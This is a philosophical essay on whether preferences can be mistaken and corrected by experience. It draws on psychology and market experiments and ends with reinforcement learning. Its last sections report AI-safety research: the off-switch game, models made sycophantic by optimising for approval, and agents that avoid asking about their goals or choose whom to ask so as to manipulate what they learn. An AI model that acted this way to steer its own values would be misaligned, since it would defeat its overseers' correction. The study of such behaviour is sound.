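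Committing in advance reduces the error. If every new member resolved to attend ten evenings before judging, about 17 per cent would then have an average below 0.5, whereas under Tom's rule 67 per cent would have left by the tenth evening. Denrell and March found more generally that slower or less precise learning makes people less likely to reject good options too early, but also makes them persist longer with bad ones. If the choir really was dreadful, ten evenings would be a lot of time to spend forming an accurate opinion of it.

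Other people can supply the missing experience more easily. The website *Hot Stove Effect* notes that friends and bosses get people to do things they would have avoided, so Priya's sister might drag her along to the Christmas concert. Hearing about what they missed can also help, since Denrell's 2007 model implies that it leads people to take more risks. But a long absence may undo what someone has learned. In *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007), accepting an opportunity makes a person a better judge of the next one, while refusing one puts her back where she started. Someone who has turned down every concert for ten years may judge the next invitation no better than a beginner would.

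An aversion like Priya's may last for life without being stable, because avoiding something leaves the aversion untested. Railton's learning account can explain such an aversion, but his claim that expectations tend to become accurate is much more likely to hold for things people are drawn to than for things they avoid.

### When exposure changes the liking

So far, Ruth's liking has stayed the same while she learned about it. But many tastes are acquired. Few people enjoy their first olive, and someone who comes to love olives has probably changed her taste rather than discovered that she loved them all along. Houlding similarly objects to Cyert and DeGroot's view that fashions in products support their theory. He thinks fashions are more likely to arise because people's tastes change than because people revise their beliefs about their tastes.

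The ideal Bayesian learner adapts slowly when a taste changes. Suppose Ruth's estimate has reached 0.31 after ninety-nine trips, and then her seasickness ends and her true liking jumps to 0.7. After ten more trips at the new level, her estimate will have risen only to 0.34, because she is still averaging them with ninety-nine trips that no longer reflect her liking. The fixed-rate rule would have reached about 0.66. Her estimate settled because each new trip changed it less than the one before, but this also makes it slow to adjust when her liking changes. She could allow for change by giving old trips less weight, but then her estimate would never fully settle.

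Exposure can also lead to more than one stable set of desires. Suppose sailing and singing are both worth 0.4 to a beginner, each becomes worth 0.8 with practice, and Ruth has time for only one. She will become a keen sailor if her brother invites her sailing first, or a keen singer if a choir invites her first. The difference would not be due to a mistake, because either desire would match what the activity is then worth to her. Further practice would not change either desire.

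One reply is that the way Ruth's liking would develop with practice remains fixed. She could learn about this from other people, just as someone who dislikes her first olive may believe a friend who says that the tenth is better. An accurate desire would then depend on a correct picture of the whole development, including the early unpleasantness. I think this reply works for olives, where nearly everything depends on whether the later pleasure is worth the early unpleasantness.

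It does less for the choice between sailing and singing, because a correct picture of both would leave Ruth with two equally good futures.

Ruth also has to decide what to do before her tastes change. Houlding describes a policy that Witsenhausen proposed, in which people choose as if their present preferences will last and reconsider if they don't. This spares Ruth from forecasting her own tastes, but it can commit her to choices that are expensive to reverse, such as buying a boat.

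### Adaptive preferences

Sometimes a desire changes without any exposure. In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable as his model of an adaptive preference, in which people stop wanting what they cannot have. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster thought that this happens without the person's awareness, as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

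Elster was concerned with justice. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he has to go without them, so his preference can hardly justify keeping them from him. This is a problem for the view that society should give people what they want, because on that view he seems to lose nothing by going without. The same worry arises when a woman in a village where girls do not go to school says she never wanted an education.

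Unlike Priya, who had at least one bad evening to go on, the fox has not tasted a grape. He therefore had no prediction error, and the height of a vine is no evidence about the taste of its fruit. His new attitude may last for years, but it would probably change if he could reach the grapes.

Bruckner replies in *In defense of adaptive preferences* that many preferences of this kind are rational and worth pursuing. That seems right. A woman who loses her hearing at fifty may gradually stop wanting to go to concerts and take up gardening. Her preference has adapted to what she can do, as the fox's has, but she need not tell herself that music was never any good. Bruckner separates the good cases from the bad ones by whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. The gardener would presumably pass this test, but so might the fox, if he sincerely believed the grapes were sour. His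 preference is flawed because it rests on a false belief, and adaptation matters because it is a common way of acquiring such beliefs.

### Transformative experiences

Some choices don't allow a person to try the thing first or count on staying the same afterwards. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if nobody can know what it is like without having it and it changes what the person cares about. Her main real-life example is having a child. She also imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already done it tell you that it is wonderful, but that you can't understand why while you are human.

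Paul argues that people can't make such a choice in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and asking how much they would like it. They can't imagine the outcomes properly, and it is unclear whether they should judge them by their current preferences or the ones they would have later.

People can get some evidence of how good something will be without imagining it. Houlding's shopper can ask her friends about bananas, and someone thinking of having a child can ask parents or look after a nephew for a fortnight. This is useful evidence about sleep and money, and to some extent about happiness. But the parents she asks have already changed. They may be contented, as the vampires are, only because parenthood makes people want the life it gives them.

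Adaptive utility also requires her to average over the people she might become, so she needs a common scale for what each outcome would be worth to each of them. Utility functions alone do not provide one. Houlding reports that Boutilier supplied a scale by assuming that the same outcomes would be best and worst whichever utility function turned out to be hers. But a parent's worst outcome may be the death of her child, which does not appear in the ranking of someone who stays childless. Houlding thinks the assumption is stronger than necessary and constructs a scale without it, but his shopper must still be able to compare being one sort of person with being another. Paul thinks people cannot make that comparison in advance.

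Paul suggests asking whether one wants to discover what the new life is like, including who one would become. A person can know the answer beforehand. Still, curiosity seems a weak reason to have a child, and it would be at least as strong a reason to become a vampire.

### Many end points

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that unlimited information and reflection would remove the influence of chance, so ordinary people's limited experience may not fully explain it. He discusses the view that things are valuable for a person because an idealised version of her would value them. Most people have feelings, habits and principles that partly conflict, and the idealisation is supposed to settle what their values are. They don't start with a definite set of values that one could leave alone while improving their knowledge. So one cannot object that a procedure would change a person's true values,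 since on this view those values are whatever the right procedure produces.

Carlsmith asks how to tell which procedure is right. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She would call that brainwashing now, but after reading the novel she would say it had opened her eyes. It is unclear whether her idealised self should read it.

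One could try to choose a procedure without consulting her attitudes, for example by requiring that she know everything. But the order in which she learned things might affect which desires she ended up with, and she could know all the facts without knowing how to weigh one desire against another. One could instead use the procedure she now favours, but she may be torn about that too, or favour one that protects her present opinions from challenge. Using the procedure she would favour after idealisation makes the account circular. Her approval would also be too easy to secure, because someone who has read the novel may well approve of having read it, just as someone who has undergone real brainwashing may approve of that.

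Railton can avoid part of this argument, because he thinks that facts about Lonnie's body make clear fluids good for him. A procedure that led Lonnie's informed self to recommend milk would have gone wrong. This reply helps much less with a choice between two careers.

Someone who accepts several end points can still call some desires mistaken. Carlsmith allows that different procedures may agree more than one would expect, and that even if they don't agree on everything, they may all reject some things. He thinks hardly any of a person's plausible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks. As with Brandt's test, one could call a desire mistaken if every reasonable procedure would remove it, and leave the question open where they disagree. Ruth's desire for a boat of quiet afternoons would be mistaken, since any reasonable procedure would take the ferries into account. Whether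 she should sail or sing could stay open. The word "reasonable" has to exclude the hypnotist, and people will disagree about whether it excludes the novel, but some cases are clear despite that disagreement.

Carlsmith prefers to treat idealised selves as advisers whom a person may heed or ignore. When these selves disagree, he thinks, she has to shape who she is by choosing, and no further fact about what she would have valued can settle the choice. This resembles Scanlon's point about choosing a career. It fits Ruth's choice between the boat and the choir well, but it fits Lonnie's choice between milk and water poorly, because he could choose wrongly however firmly he committed himself.

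Even if all the end points agreed, that would not show that a desire was accurate. The altruist who reads the novel may find that everything that happens to her afterwards confirms her new outlook, because she will judge it all as an egoist. Joan might stay ashamed of wanting to dance in each of fifty plausible versions of her life. That would support the shame only if some of those lives included an experience that could have shown her she was wrong. But in all fifty she may have found a reason to leave the wedding before the band began, and so missed any such experience.

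## What do experiments show about how people's preferences settle?

Joan may never have the one evening from which she could learn that she was wrong. In an experiment, researchers decide who has an experience and who doesn't, which makes it easier to see how the experience affects what people want. The cleanest experiments of this kind used rats.

### Tasting the food again

In a study published in 1991, the psychologists Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson let thirsty rats press a lever for sugar water in a single session, then injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. They injected some rats immediately, so that those rats came to associate the illness with the sugar, and others after a delay, so that they did not. Some rats in each group then drank sugar water again, while the rest drank plain water. Finally, all the rats went back to the lever, which no longer delivered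 anything. Illness reduced lever pressing only in rats that had tasted the sugar again since falling ill (recounted in Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*).

An animal has to learn what a food is worth to it in its present state by eating the food in that state. Balleine and Dickinson call this incentive learning. New attractions form the same way. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, describe rats that learned to press a lever for food when they were well fed. When the rats were made hungry, they did not press more until they had eaten that food while hungry.

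This fits Railton's learning account well. In an experiment from the 2005 paper, the lever was not in the chamber when the rats tasted the sugar again, and they got nothing to drink in the test that followed. They had no chance to learn that pressing led to something nasty, so they must have worked less for the sugar because the second taste had made them value it less.

Preferences can sometimes change what an animal does without renewed contact with the object. The psychologist Robert Rescorla trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then made them ill once after one of the foods. They immediately cut back on the action that had produced that food, before tasting it again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that this depended on how closely the action preceded the food. They trained sixteen rats to perform two actions in order, with sugar water following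 the second. The next day, rats that had fallen ill straight after the sugar performed the second action less than rats that had fallen ill six hours later, but they performed the first just as often. In a further experiment, all sixteen rats fell ill, and the half that then tasted the sugar again performed the first action less too. When the actions began to produce sugar once more, both groups soon cut back on both, so the sugar had been just as aversive to the rats that had kept working for it without tasting it again.

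*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, describes rats that had only ever seen a stick appear just before an unpleasantly salty spray. After an injection made them feel starved of salt, they ran to the stick and gnawed at it the next time it appeared, before they had tasted any salt in that state. In Berridge's terms, they wanted the salt before they had ever liked it.

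Burton and Balleine explain the difference by separating responses to a cue from actions that an animal performs to get a result. A change in the body's needs alters responses to a cue directly, but it alters the actions only after the animal has tasted the result again. They think habits are more like responses to cues, and *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports that the effect of re-tasting depends on how much training the rats have had. *Preference vs Aversion*, a set of lecture slides, concludes that philosophers are wrong to assume a single system that integrates belief, desire and intention. If so, Railton's account may describe only part of what moves an animal. That part is important because it covers what the animal does in order to get something, but it may not include cravings set off by a cue.

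The rat experiment also shows that contact can correct a desire without making it accurate in every sense. The lithium had made the rats ill, and the sugar was harmless. Tasting the sugar again brought their desire into line with their disgust, but the disgust came from a coincidence the experimenters arranged. Chappell's dislike of ice cream, acquired from headaches he could have avoided, has the same flaw.

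### Practice in markets

The economist Charles Plott gave experience a similar role in human choice in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to his discovered-preference hypothesis, people choose short-sightedly and inconsistently when a task is new to them, but practice, incentives and feedback lead them to stable preferences. Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, call the evidence for this hypothesis mixed.

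Calling preferences "discovered" implies that they already existed, like the fixed liking that an ideal learner estimates. *Preference Discovery* makes this assumption and simulates the learning of tastes in an experiment. Its results indicate that people may never finish discovering what they like if trying things is costly, as one would expect from the hot stove effect.

Much of the evidence from real markets concerns the endowment effect, people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would have paid to get it. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, List (2003) tested this at a sports-card show. He gave each of 148 people one of two souvenirs of similar value and asked whether they wanted to swap it for the other. Since the souvenirs were assigned at random, about half should have wanted to swap if ownership made no difference. Fewer than a quarter of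 the ordinary collectors did, compared with about 45 per cent of the dealers. Collectors who frequently traded behaved much like dealers.

People who don't get attached to things may be more likely to become dealers. List (2003) considered this and still found that experience played a significant part. List (2011) then arranged for people to gain market experience, instead of comparing those who had sought it out with those who had not, and concluded that experience alone can eliminate the endowment effect.

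On his website, the psychologist Dan Ariely describes a contrary result from a student, Sean Tamm, who gave mugs to half of a group of 30 car salespeople and 46 estate agents. Those with mugs asked about three times as much for them as the others would pay. This is weak evidence against List, because it comes from a student project and because car salespeople do not usually sell their own belongings at work.

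It is less clear what List's traders had learned. In 2004 he repeated the test with mugs and chocolate bars, again with people from the sports-card market, and found a weaker endowment effect only among those with intensive trading experience. But their experience was with cards, and swapping cards doesn't teach people how much they like mugs. It seems more likely that they had learned to be relaxed about swapping, which is useful but is not knowledge of their tastes. Experience also doesn't remove every inconsistency in how people value things. In 2002 List found that even professional dealers might value a set of good cards more highly than the same set with some inferior cards added, when they saw only one of the two sets.

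These experiments give much stronger support to the claim that practice makes choices more consistent than to the claim that it makes desires accurate. *Constructing Stable Preferences* describes the process without assuming that there was anything to discover. Someone buying her first pushchair has to wonder how much its weight matters, whereas an experienced parent would accept a narrower range of pushchairs. The parent may have narrowed the range by discovering what she wanted or simply by deciding.

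### Arbitrary but coherent valuations

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec argued in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) that people can form preferences with almost no basis for them. They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered about $16. Yet almost all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one.

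This result is a problem for anyone who takes coherence as a sign that preferences are well founded. Each student's offers started from an arbitrary level but varied sensibly from product to product, so an economist who saw only that variation would have found nothing wrong with them.

Another of their experiments tested whether repeated exposure corrects the influence of the first price people consider. The researchers played an unpleasant noise to 132 students and asked some whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents and others for 50 cents. The students then named the smallest payment they would accept for 10, 30 or 60 seconds more, and heard the noise if a randomly drawn price was high enough. Over nine rounds, students who had first considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Both groups asked for more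 when the noise was longer. The groups' prices did not converge as the students heard the noise repeatedly. Prices also did not converge in a further experiment in which participants bid against each other in repeated markets.

Perhaps the students were right about the noise and only the prices they put on it were arbitrary. They all wanted to avoid it and knew that a minute of it was worse than ten seconds. They could learn how unpleasant it was by listening again, but not how many cents that was worth. A later experiment by the same researchers weakens this explanation. They asked some students whether they would pay to hear Ariely read poetry, and others whether they would listen if he paid them. Afterwards the first group tended to offer money and the second to demand it, so the question had affected whether they saw the reading as a treat or a chore. However, these students had not yet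 heard the reading, and they might have found out whether they liked it by listening for an hour.

The effect now looks smaller than it did in 2003. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a much weaker effect, which could have been due to chance. In 2020 Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof asked a large sample of people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at an obviously random price, and the price had no reliable effect on how they valued the wine. A 2021 meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides combined several dozen such studies and still found a moderate effect overall. It seems that an irrelevant number can raise or lower a valuation, but rarely by as much as it did for the keyboard.

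### Explaining one's reasons

The noise experiment gave people exposure without much reason to reflect. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler did roughly the opposite. They had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked for a consumer magazine. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while others wrote about something unrelated. The ratings of students who wrote about something unrelated correlated fairly well with those of the trained tasters (0.55). For students who analysed their reasons, the correlation was only 0.11.

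Expert opinion is an odd standard here, because a student who likes a runny jam that the experts despise is not wrong about what she likes. Wilson and colleagues used a better standard, later satisfaction, in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993). Students chose a poster to take home from a selection that included humorous posters and reproductions of paintings by artists such as Monet. Of the students who had analysed their reasons, 36 per cent chose a humorous poster, compared with 5 per cent of those who had not. When the researchers telephoned a few weeks later, the students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their choice.

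Wilson proposes that people asked for reasons mention whatever is easy to put into words, and then adjust their liking to match what they have said. It is much easier to say what is good about a picture of a cat with a funny caption than to say why one would enjoy waking up to a Monet. People who choose the cat picture still have it after the adjustment wears off.

Tooming judges a desire by whether its object satisfies the person, and by that standard reflection had made some of these desires worse. Brandt could answer that the students did not do what he recommends. They brought a few facts to mind because those facts were easy to express, whereas cognitive psychotherapy requires bringing all the relevant facts to mind, vividly and repeatedly. This answer defends his definition of a rational desire, but it is little help to someone choosing a poster, because nobody has all the relevant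 facts in mind when she reflects. An earlier experiment is more encouraging. In 1989, Wilson, Dolores Kraft and Dana Dunn found that explaining an attitude disrupted it mainly in people who knew little about its object. Listing reasons would therefore have been more likely to disrupt Ruth's attitude to sailing before she had ever sailed than after a season of it.

The jam and poster studies were small, and later tests of related claims have had mixed results. In 1996, Gary Levine, Jamin Halberstadt and Robert Goldstone found that people who gave reasons for their ratings of faces weighed the features less consistently. In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested a more ambitious claim, that people choose better after a distraction than after careful thought. They found no such advantage in an experiment with 399 people or in a meta-analysis of earlier work. Asking people for reasons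 may well disturb their preferences, particularly uninformed ones, but there is not enough evidence to conclude that people should avoid thinking about what they want.

### Forecasting how it will feel

Sidgwick's definition of a person's good relies on a perfect forecast of what each course of action would be like. Researchers who study affective forecasting measure how far people's actual forecasts fall short. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Daniel Gilbert and colleagues studied academics who were waiting to hear whether they would get tenure, a permanent university post. The academics predicted how happy they would be in the years after each outcome. Gilbert's team compared these predictions with the happiness reported by people who had received a decision within the previous five years.

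| Average happiness on a seven-point scale | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| After getting tenure | about 5.9 | about 5.2 |
| After being refused it | about 3.4 | about 4.7 |
| Difference | 2.5 | 0.5 |

If people want tenure in proportion to how much happier they expect it to make them, these figures suggest that they want it about five times too much. Most of the error is in their predictions of how they would feel if they were refused it. Gilbert and colleagues thought people overlook how readily they will come to terms with a disappointment, for example by finding fault with the department or taking up something else.

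This sort of error could survive much reflection, because the academics knew the profession well and had good reason to think hard about their prospects. But the predictions and the reported results came from different people, and academics who had been refused tenure may have come to want different things, as people with adaptive preferences do. If so, their contentment would not show that tenure would have added so little to the lives they had originally wanted.

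Linda Levine and colleagues made a more general criticism in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012). They pointed out that people asked how they will feel after an event naturally take the question to be about their feelings towards the event, but researchers often ask those who have lived through it how they feel in general, without mentioning it. When Levine and colleagues made the two questions match, people forecast the intensity of their feelings much more accurately. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that the bias also appears in studies without this fault. Both sides could be partly right. A woman may correctly predict that she will always wince when she thinks of being refused tenure, but overestimate how often she will think of it. When she is deciding how much to want tenure, an error about frequency is more serious than one about intensity.

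### Moral change or noise?

All of these experiments involve something that people can taste, hear, own or live with. Most people have no such direct experience to draw on when they judge who should receive a donated kidney. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and any violent crimes committed. Participants made 60 choices per session, in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

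On average, people changed their answers to the repeated choices about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when nearly all the features favoured one patient, and much less consistent when some features favoured one patient and some the other. People who considered more features were also less consistent, and people who took longer to answer were modestly less consistent.

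These percentages cannot show whether people were learning. Suppose two people each face the same choice ten times, and each picks the younger patient six times and the older patient four times. One picks the younger patient the first six times, then thinks about the waiting list and switches to the older patient. The other makes her choices in no particular order. Both gave their usual answer 60 per cent of the time, so they get the same stability score, although only the first seems to have changed her mind.

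Keswani and colleagues therefore also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session and checked how closely that person's models agreed. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. If people had only made random slips at a constant rate, sessions a week apart should have agreed as well as sessions a day apart. Such slips were therefore probably not the only cause, but the correlation is weak, and growing boredom could also explain it.

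The researchers then divided people at the median on both measures. The 147 who were relatively stable on both relied increasingly on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they really thought, or they may have got tired and taken a short cut. The 153 who were relatively unstable on both kept using many features but changed how much weight they gave them. Models trained on each person's own answers were wrong about this group 16 percentage points more often. These people may still have been forming their views, or they may have been answering carelessly.

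Since participants never saw what happened to either patient, any learning had to come from reflection. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from choices alone why people changed, and need to ask for their reasons. Asking is sensible, but the poster study suggests that it could change the preference they hope to explain.

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) asked 30 participants to judge either whether a character in a simple farming game was behaving respectfully or what a driverless car should do in an unavoidable accident. A program built on a language model guessed which features each person was relying on, suggested others and invited a response. Each participant then judged 50 new cases. The program predicted these judgements 9 to 12 per cent more accurately than a version that collected explanations without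 prompting reflection.

The conversation may have brought out standards that the participants already had, or given them new ones that they applied for the next half hour. Either would make their judgements easier to predict. Asking them again a month later would have helped to distinguish the two, since the students who had talked themselves into choosing a humorous poster realized this only after it had been on the wall for a few weeks.

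## Which preferences can a reinforcement learner correct from evidence?

When someone's tastes change, it is hard to tell whether she has corrected a mistake about what she likes or come to like something else. The difference is easier to see in reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, because programmers specify what counts as success and the program separately learns what to expect.

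Haas explains the basic terms in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind. A program, called an agent, is in some state, such as a square on a board, and chooses an action. The environment, everything outside the agent, then puts the agent in a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent chooses actions by a rule, called its policy, and its task is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

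The reward function sets the reward for each outcome, while the value function is the agent's learned estimate of how much reward will follow from each state. In Haas's example of making coffee, drinking the coffee may be rewarding in itself and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but grinding has a high value because coffee usually follows. Its value depends on the agent's policy, since grinding has no value for someone who then leaves the house.

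### Learning before the outcome

The rule that lowered Ruth's estimate of sailing compared each estimate with the experience that followed. Temporal-difference learning also compares an estimate with the next estimate. In an example that Haas takes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, a forecaster says on Monday that there is a 90 per cent chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday lowers this to 60 per cent. She can conclude before Saturday that 90 per cent was too high for a Monday like that one.

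The rule is

new estimate = old estimate + rate × (reward + discount × estimate for the next state − old estimate).

The discount is a number below 1 that makes a reward count for less the later it comes. Suppose state A gives a reward of 0 and always leads to state B, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. With a discount of 0.9, B is worth 1 and A is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The table shows a learner's estimates when both start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5.

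| After run | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.450 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| 10 | 0.890 | 0.999 |

After the first run, the estimate for A is still 0, because A gives no reward and the learner does not yet expect any from B. After that, A's estimate rises because B's has risen, although A never gives a reward. According to Haas, researchers found in the mid-1990s that this algorithm closely describes how dopamine neurons fire, which is some reason to think that people's expectations spread backwards in the same way.

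### When the estimates settle

A standard result guarantees that a learner's estimates will converge on the correct values if it follows a fixed policy, keeps a separate estimate for each state, and keeps visiting every state in a world that doesn't change. The learning rate must also shrink, slowly enough that the rates add up to infinity but fast enough that their squares have a finite sum. A rate of 1/*n* on the *n*th visit meets both conditions. The rewards in the example never vary, so a fixed rate works there too.

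Most real problems have too many states for this. The learner instead calculates its estimates from a smaller set of shared numbers, so experience of one state changes its estimates for others. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a two-state example of how this can fail badly. State 1 leads to state 2, which leads back to itself. The learner adjusts a single number, θ, and estimates the value of state 1 as θ and of state 2 as 2θ. Every reward is 0, so the correct value of θ is 0.

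Suppose θ starts at 1 and the discount is 0.99. The estimate for state 1 is then 1, but the discounted estimate for state 2 is 1.98, so the learner raises θ. That also raises the estimate for state 2, so the estimate for state 1 remains too low. Visits to state 2 lower θ only slightly, because the estimate there is 2 and its target is 1.98. If 99 per cent of the data come from state 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, θ grows by almost 10 per cent per update on average and reaches about 100 after fifty updates. If the data came from letting the process run, nearly all of them would come from state 2, and θ would slowly shrink to 0.

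Ruth would make a similar mistake if she assumed that a long cruise is twice as good as a day out, kept raising her opinion of days out because they prepared her for a cruise, and rarely went on a cruise.

Sutton and Andrew Barto call the combination behind this the "deadly triad": the learner calculates estimates from shared numbers, updates one estimate from another, and learns from data that do not match the policy it is evaluating. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), any two of these are safe together, but all three allow the estimates to grow without limit. The backgammon program TD-Gammon used the first two and succeeded because it learned from its own games. The claim about pairs is probably too optimistic for neural networks, since *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the guarantees are better for linear estimates, such as θ and 2θ. But the triad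 does not always cause trouble. The deep Q-network has all three ingredients, and *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) counts it among the most successful practical algorithms, although nobody fully understands such methods in theory.

### Two learners with opposite rewards

Suppose the estimates do converge. Two learners operate identical pumps beside identical ponds. One lever fills the pond, the other drains it, and pulling either ends the run. The first learner's reward function gives 1 for a full pond and −1 for an empty one, while the second learner's gives the opposite. After enough runs, with a discount of 0.9, they have these estimates:

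| | Full pond | Empty pond | Start, given the learner's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First learner | 1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Second learner | −1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Neither learner has any prediction error left, and each has coherent preferences. Both have also learned the same facts about what each lever does, so neither lacks information that the other has. If someone swapped the levers, both would make mistakes for a while, learn the new arrangement and go back to pursuing opposite aims.

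Evidence has corrected both value functions but neither reward function. More evidence would not change the reward functions, because a prediction error measures how far an estimate is from the reward, and the reward function sets the reward. Hume's mistaken longing for a fruit corresponds to an error in the value function. His claim that no preference is in itself contrary to reason is about something more like a reward function.

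A reward function can still be mistaken by somebody else's standard. Haas points out that researchers use it to tell an agent what they want it to achieve, and they may tell it the wrong thing. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, mentions language models that became too flattering because developers had optimised them for users' approval. If the villagers want a full pond, whoever wrote the second learner's reward function made a serious mistake, but the learner gets exactly the reward it expects, so the mistake causes no prediction error.

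### What could correct a reward function?

Railton's learning account looks like a theory of the value function. Disappointment lowered the lawyer's expectations, but her story includes no test of whether she was satisfied by the right things. Railton could reply that none is needed, because the life is bad for her given what she is like and might suit someone else. He already accepts that people with unusual makeups could have an interest in something cruel, so he can also accept that two people as different as the pond learners both have accurate desires. But he also thinks that a husband who has stopped noticing breakfast with his wife is making a mistake. That mistake is in how much the experience counts for, which the prediction error cannot correct.

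It is unclear where people's rewards come from. Haas discusses what Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield call the paradox of reward. A video game awards points for finishing a level, but nothing in the world awards points for eating an apple, so the eater's brain has to turn the taste into a reward. Mechanisms that do this may have evolved. People may also set goals, such as getting married or going to graduate school, and find things rewarding to the extent that they bring those goals closer.

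If so, people can change some of their rewards by changing their goals. Perhaps each step towards partnership was rewarding for the lawyer because she had made partnership a goal. But she was disappointed after she reached it, so she must have been judging her days by something other than the goal, presumably by how they felt. In that case, her feelings served as the reward, and her goal was another estimate that she could correct by them. This raises the question of whether her feelings are also an estimate that something else could correct.

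A learner with several sources of reward might use some to correct others, as the sailors on Neurath's ship stand on some planks while replacing others. The lawyer's loneliness could count against her love of her work, and her pride in that work against her wish for company. But the result might only reflect which reward was stronger. Natural selection also changes what animals find rewarding, since those that enjoyed poisonous berries left few descendants. But it favours whatever leads to offspring, which may not be good for the animal.

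### Learners that are uncertain about their goals

Designers can also build a learner that is unsure which reward function is right and tries to find out. Hudson describes an example, the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. A robot tries to do what is best for a person but is not sure what that is. Suppose it gives an action a 60 per cent chance of being worth 1 to her and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the robot first gives her the chance to switch it off, and she knows what she wants, she will allow the action if it is worth 1 and stop it, for a value of 0, if it is worth −1. The expected value is then 0.6, so the robot does better to let her decide. A robot that was certain the action was worth 1 would gain nothing by waiting.

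Hudson adds that the robot might not defer to someone who has only part of the relevant information. Hudson also notes that the result assumes the robot is already trying to serve the person, and that getting a robot to do this is a difficult open problem.

A pond learner that began equally confident in the two reward functions could ask the villagers and adopt their aim, and evidence would then have corrected its goal. But the learner still needs a rule for what counts as evidence about the goal, and asking the villagers does not test that rule. If one learner took the villagers at their word and another took them to mean the opposite, the two would end up with opposed goals again, however many villagers they asked.

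### Steering what it learns

A reinforcement learner has to act while it is still learning what to aim for, and its current values may give it a motive to interfere with what it learns. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with an agent that gives equal probability to two views, that baking cakes is right and that killing people is right. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask which is right, and it will accept any answer.

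Suppose the agent judges its future actions by its present, divided values, so one cake is worth 0.5 to it and three deaths are worth 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up with either, for an average of 1. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. The obvious fix is to judge each outcome by the values the agent would have by then. Asking is now worth an average of 2, because the agent would end up with either one cake or three deaths and would fully value whichever it got.

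This repair fails if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking is then worth only 1, but not asking is still worth 1.5 because the agent stays undecided until it hears the answer, so it prefers not to hear it. If it could instead make three cakes but cause only one death, it would strongly prefer to have someone confirm that cakes were right, even if it had to give up some value to get that confirmation.

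Ordinary Bayesian learning about facts does not allow this, because the learner cannot predict which way it will revise an estimate. Armstrong proposes a similar condition for values: no action may change the probability that the agent should expect to assign to a goal after learning more. This is not quite enough, because the agent may still want to avoid hearing that the right goal is whichever one is harder to achieve, even though this news makes neither cakes nor deaths more likely to be the right goal in advance. The condition therefore has to hold given any fact.

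Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, trained learners on a small grid that represented a child choosing a career. The first parent the child asks decides whether it will become a banker or a doctor. Money on one square is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope on another is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the learner asked neither and went straight for the money. It scored 4.9 by its own standard, which was still undecided between the two careers, but −0.1 by the standard either parent would have given it, when it could have scored 0.9.

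In another version, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The learner knew this, but it still went to ask the mother before collecting the money. It learned nothing from the trip, which reduced its reward from 9.9 to 9.5. It had in effect chosen its career by choosing whom to ask. Ruth would have done something similar if she had asked only her brother whether to buy a boat because she knew he would say yes.

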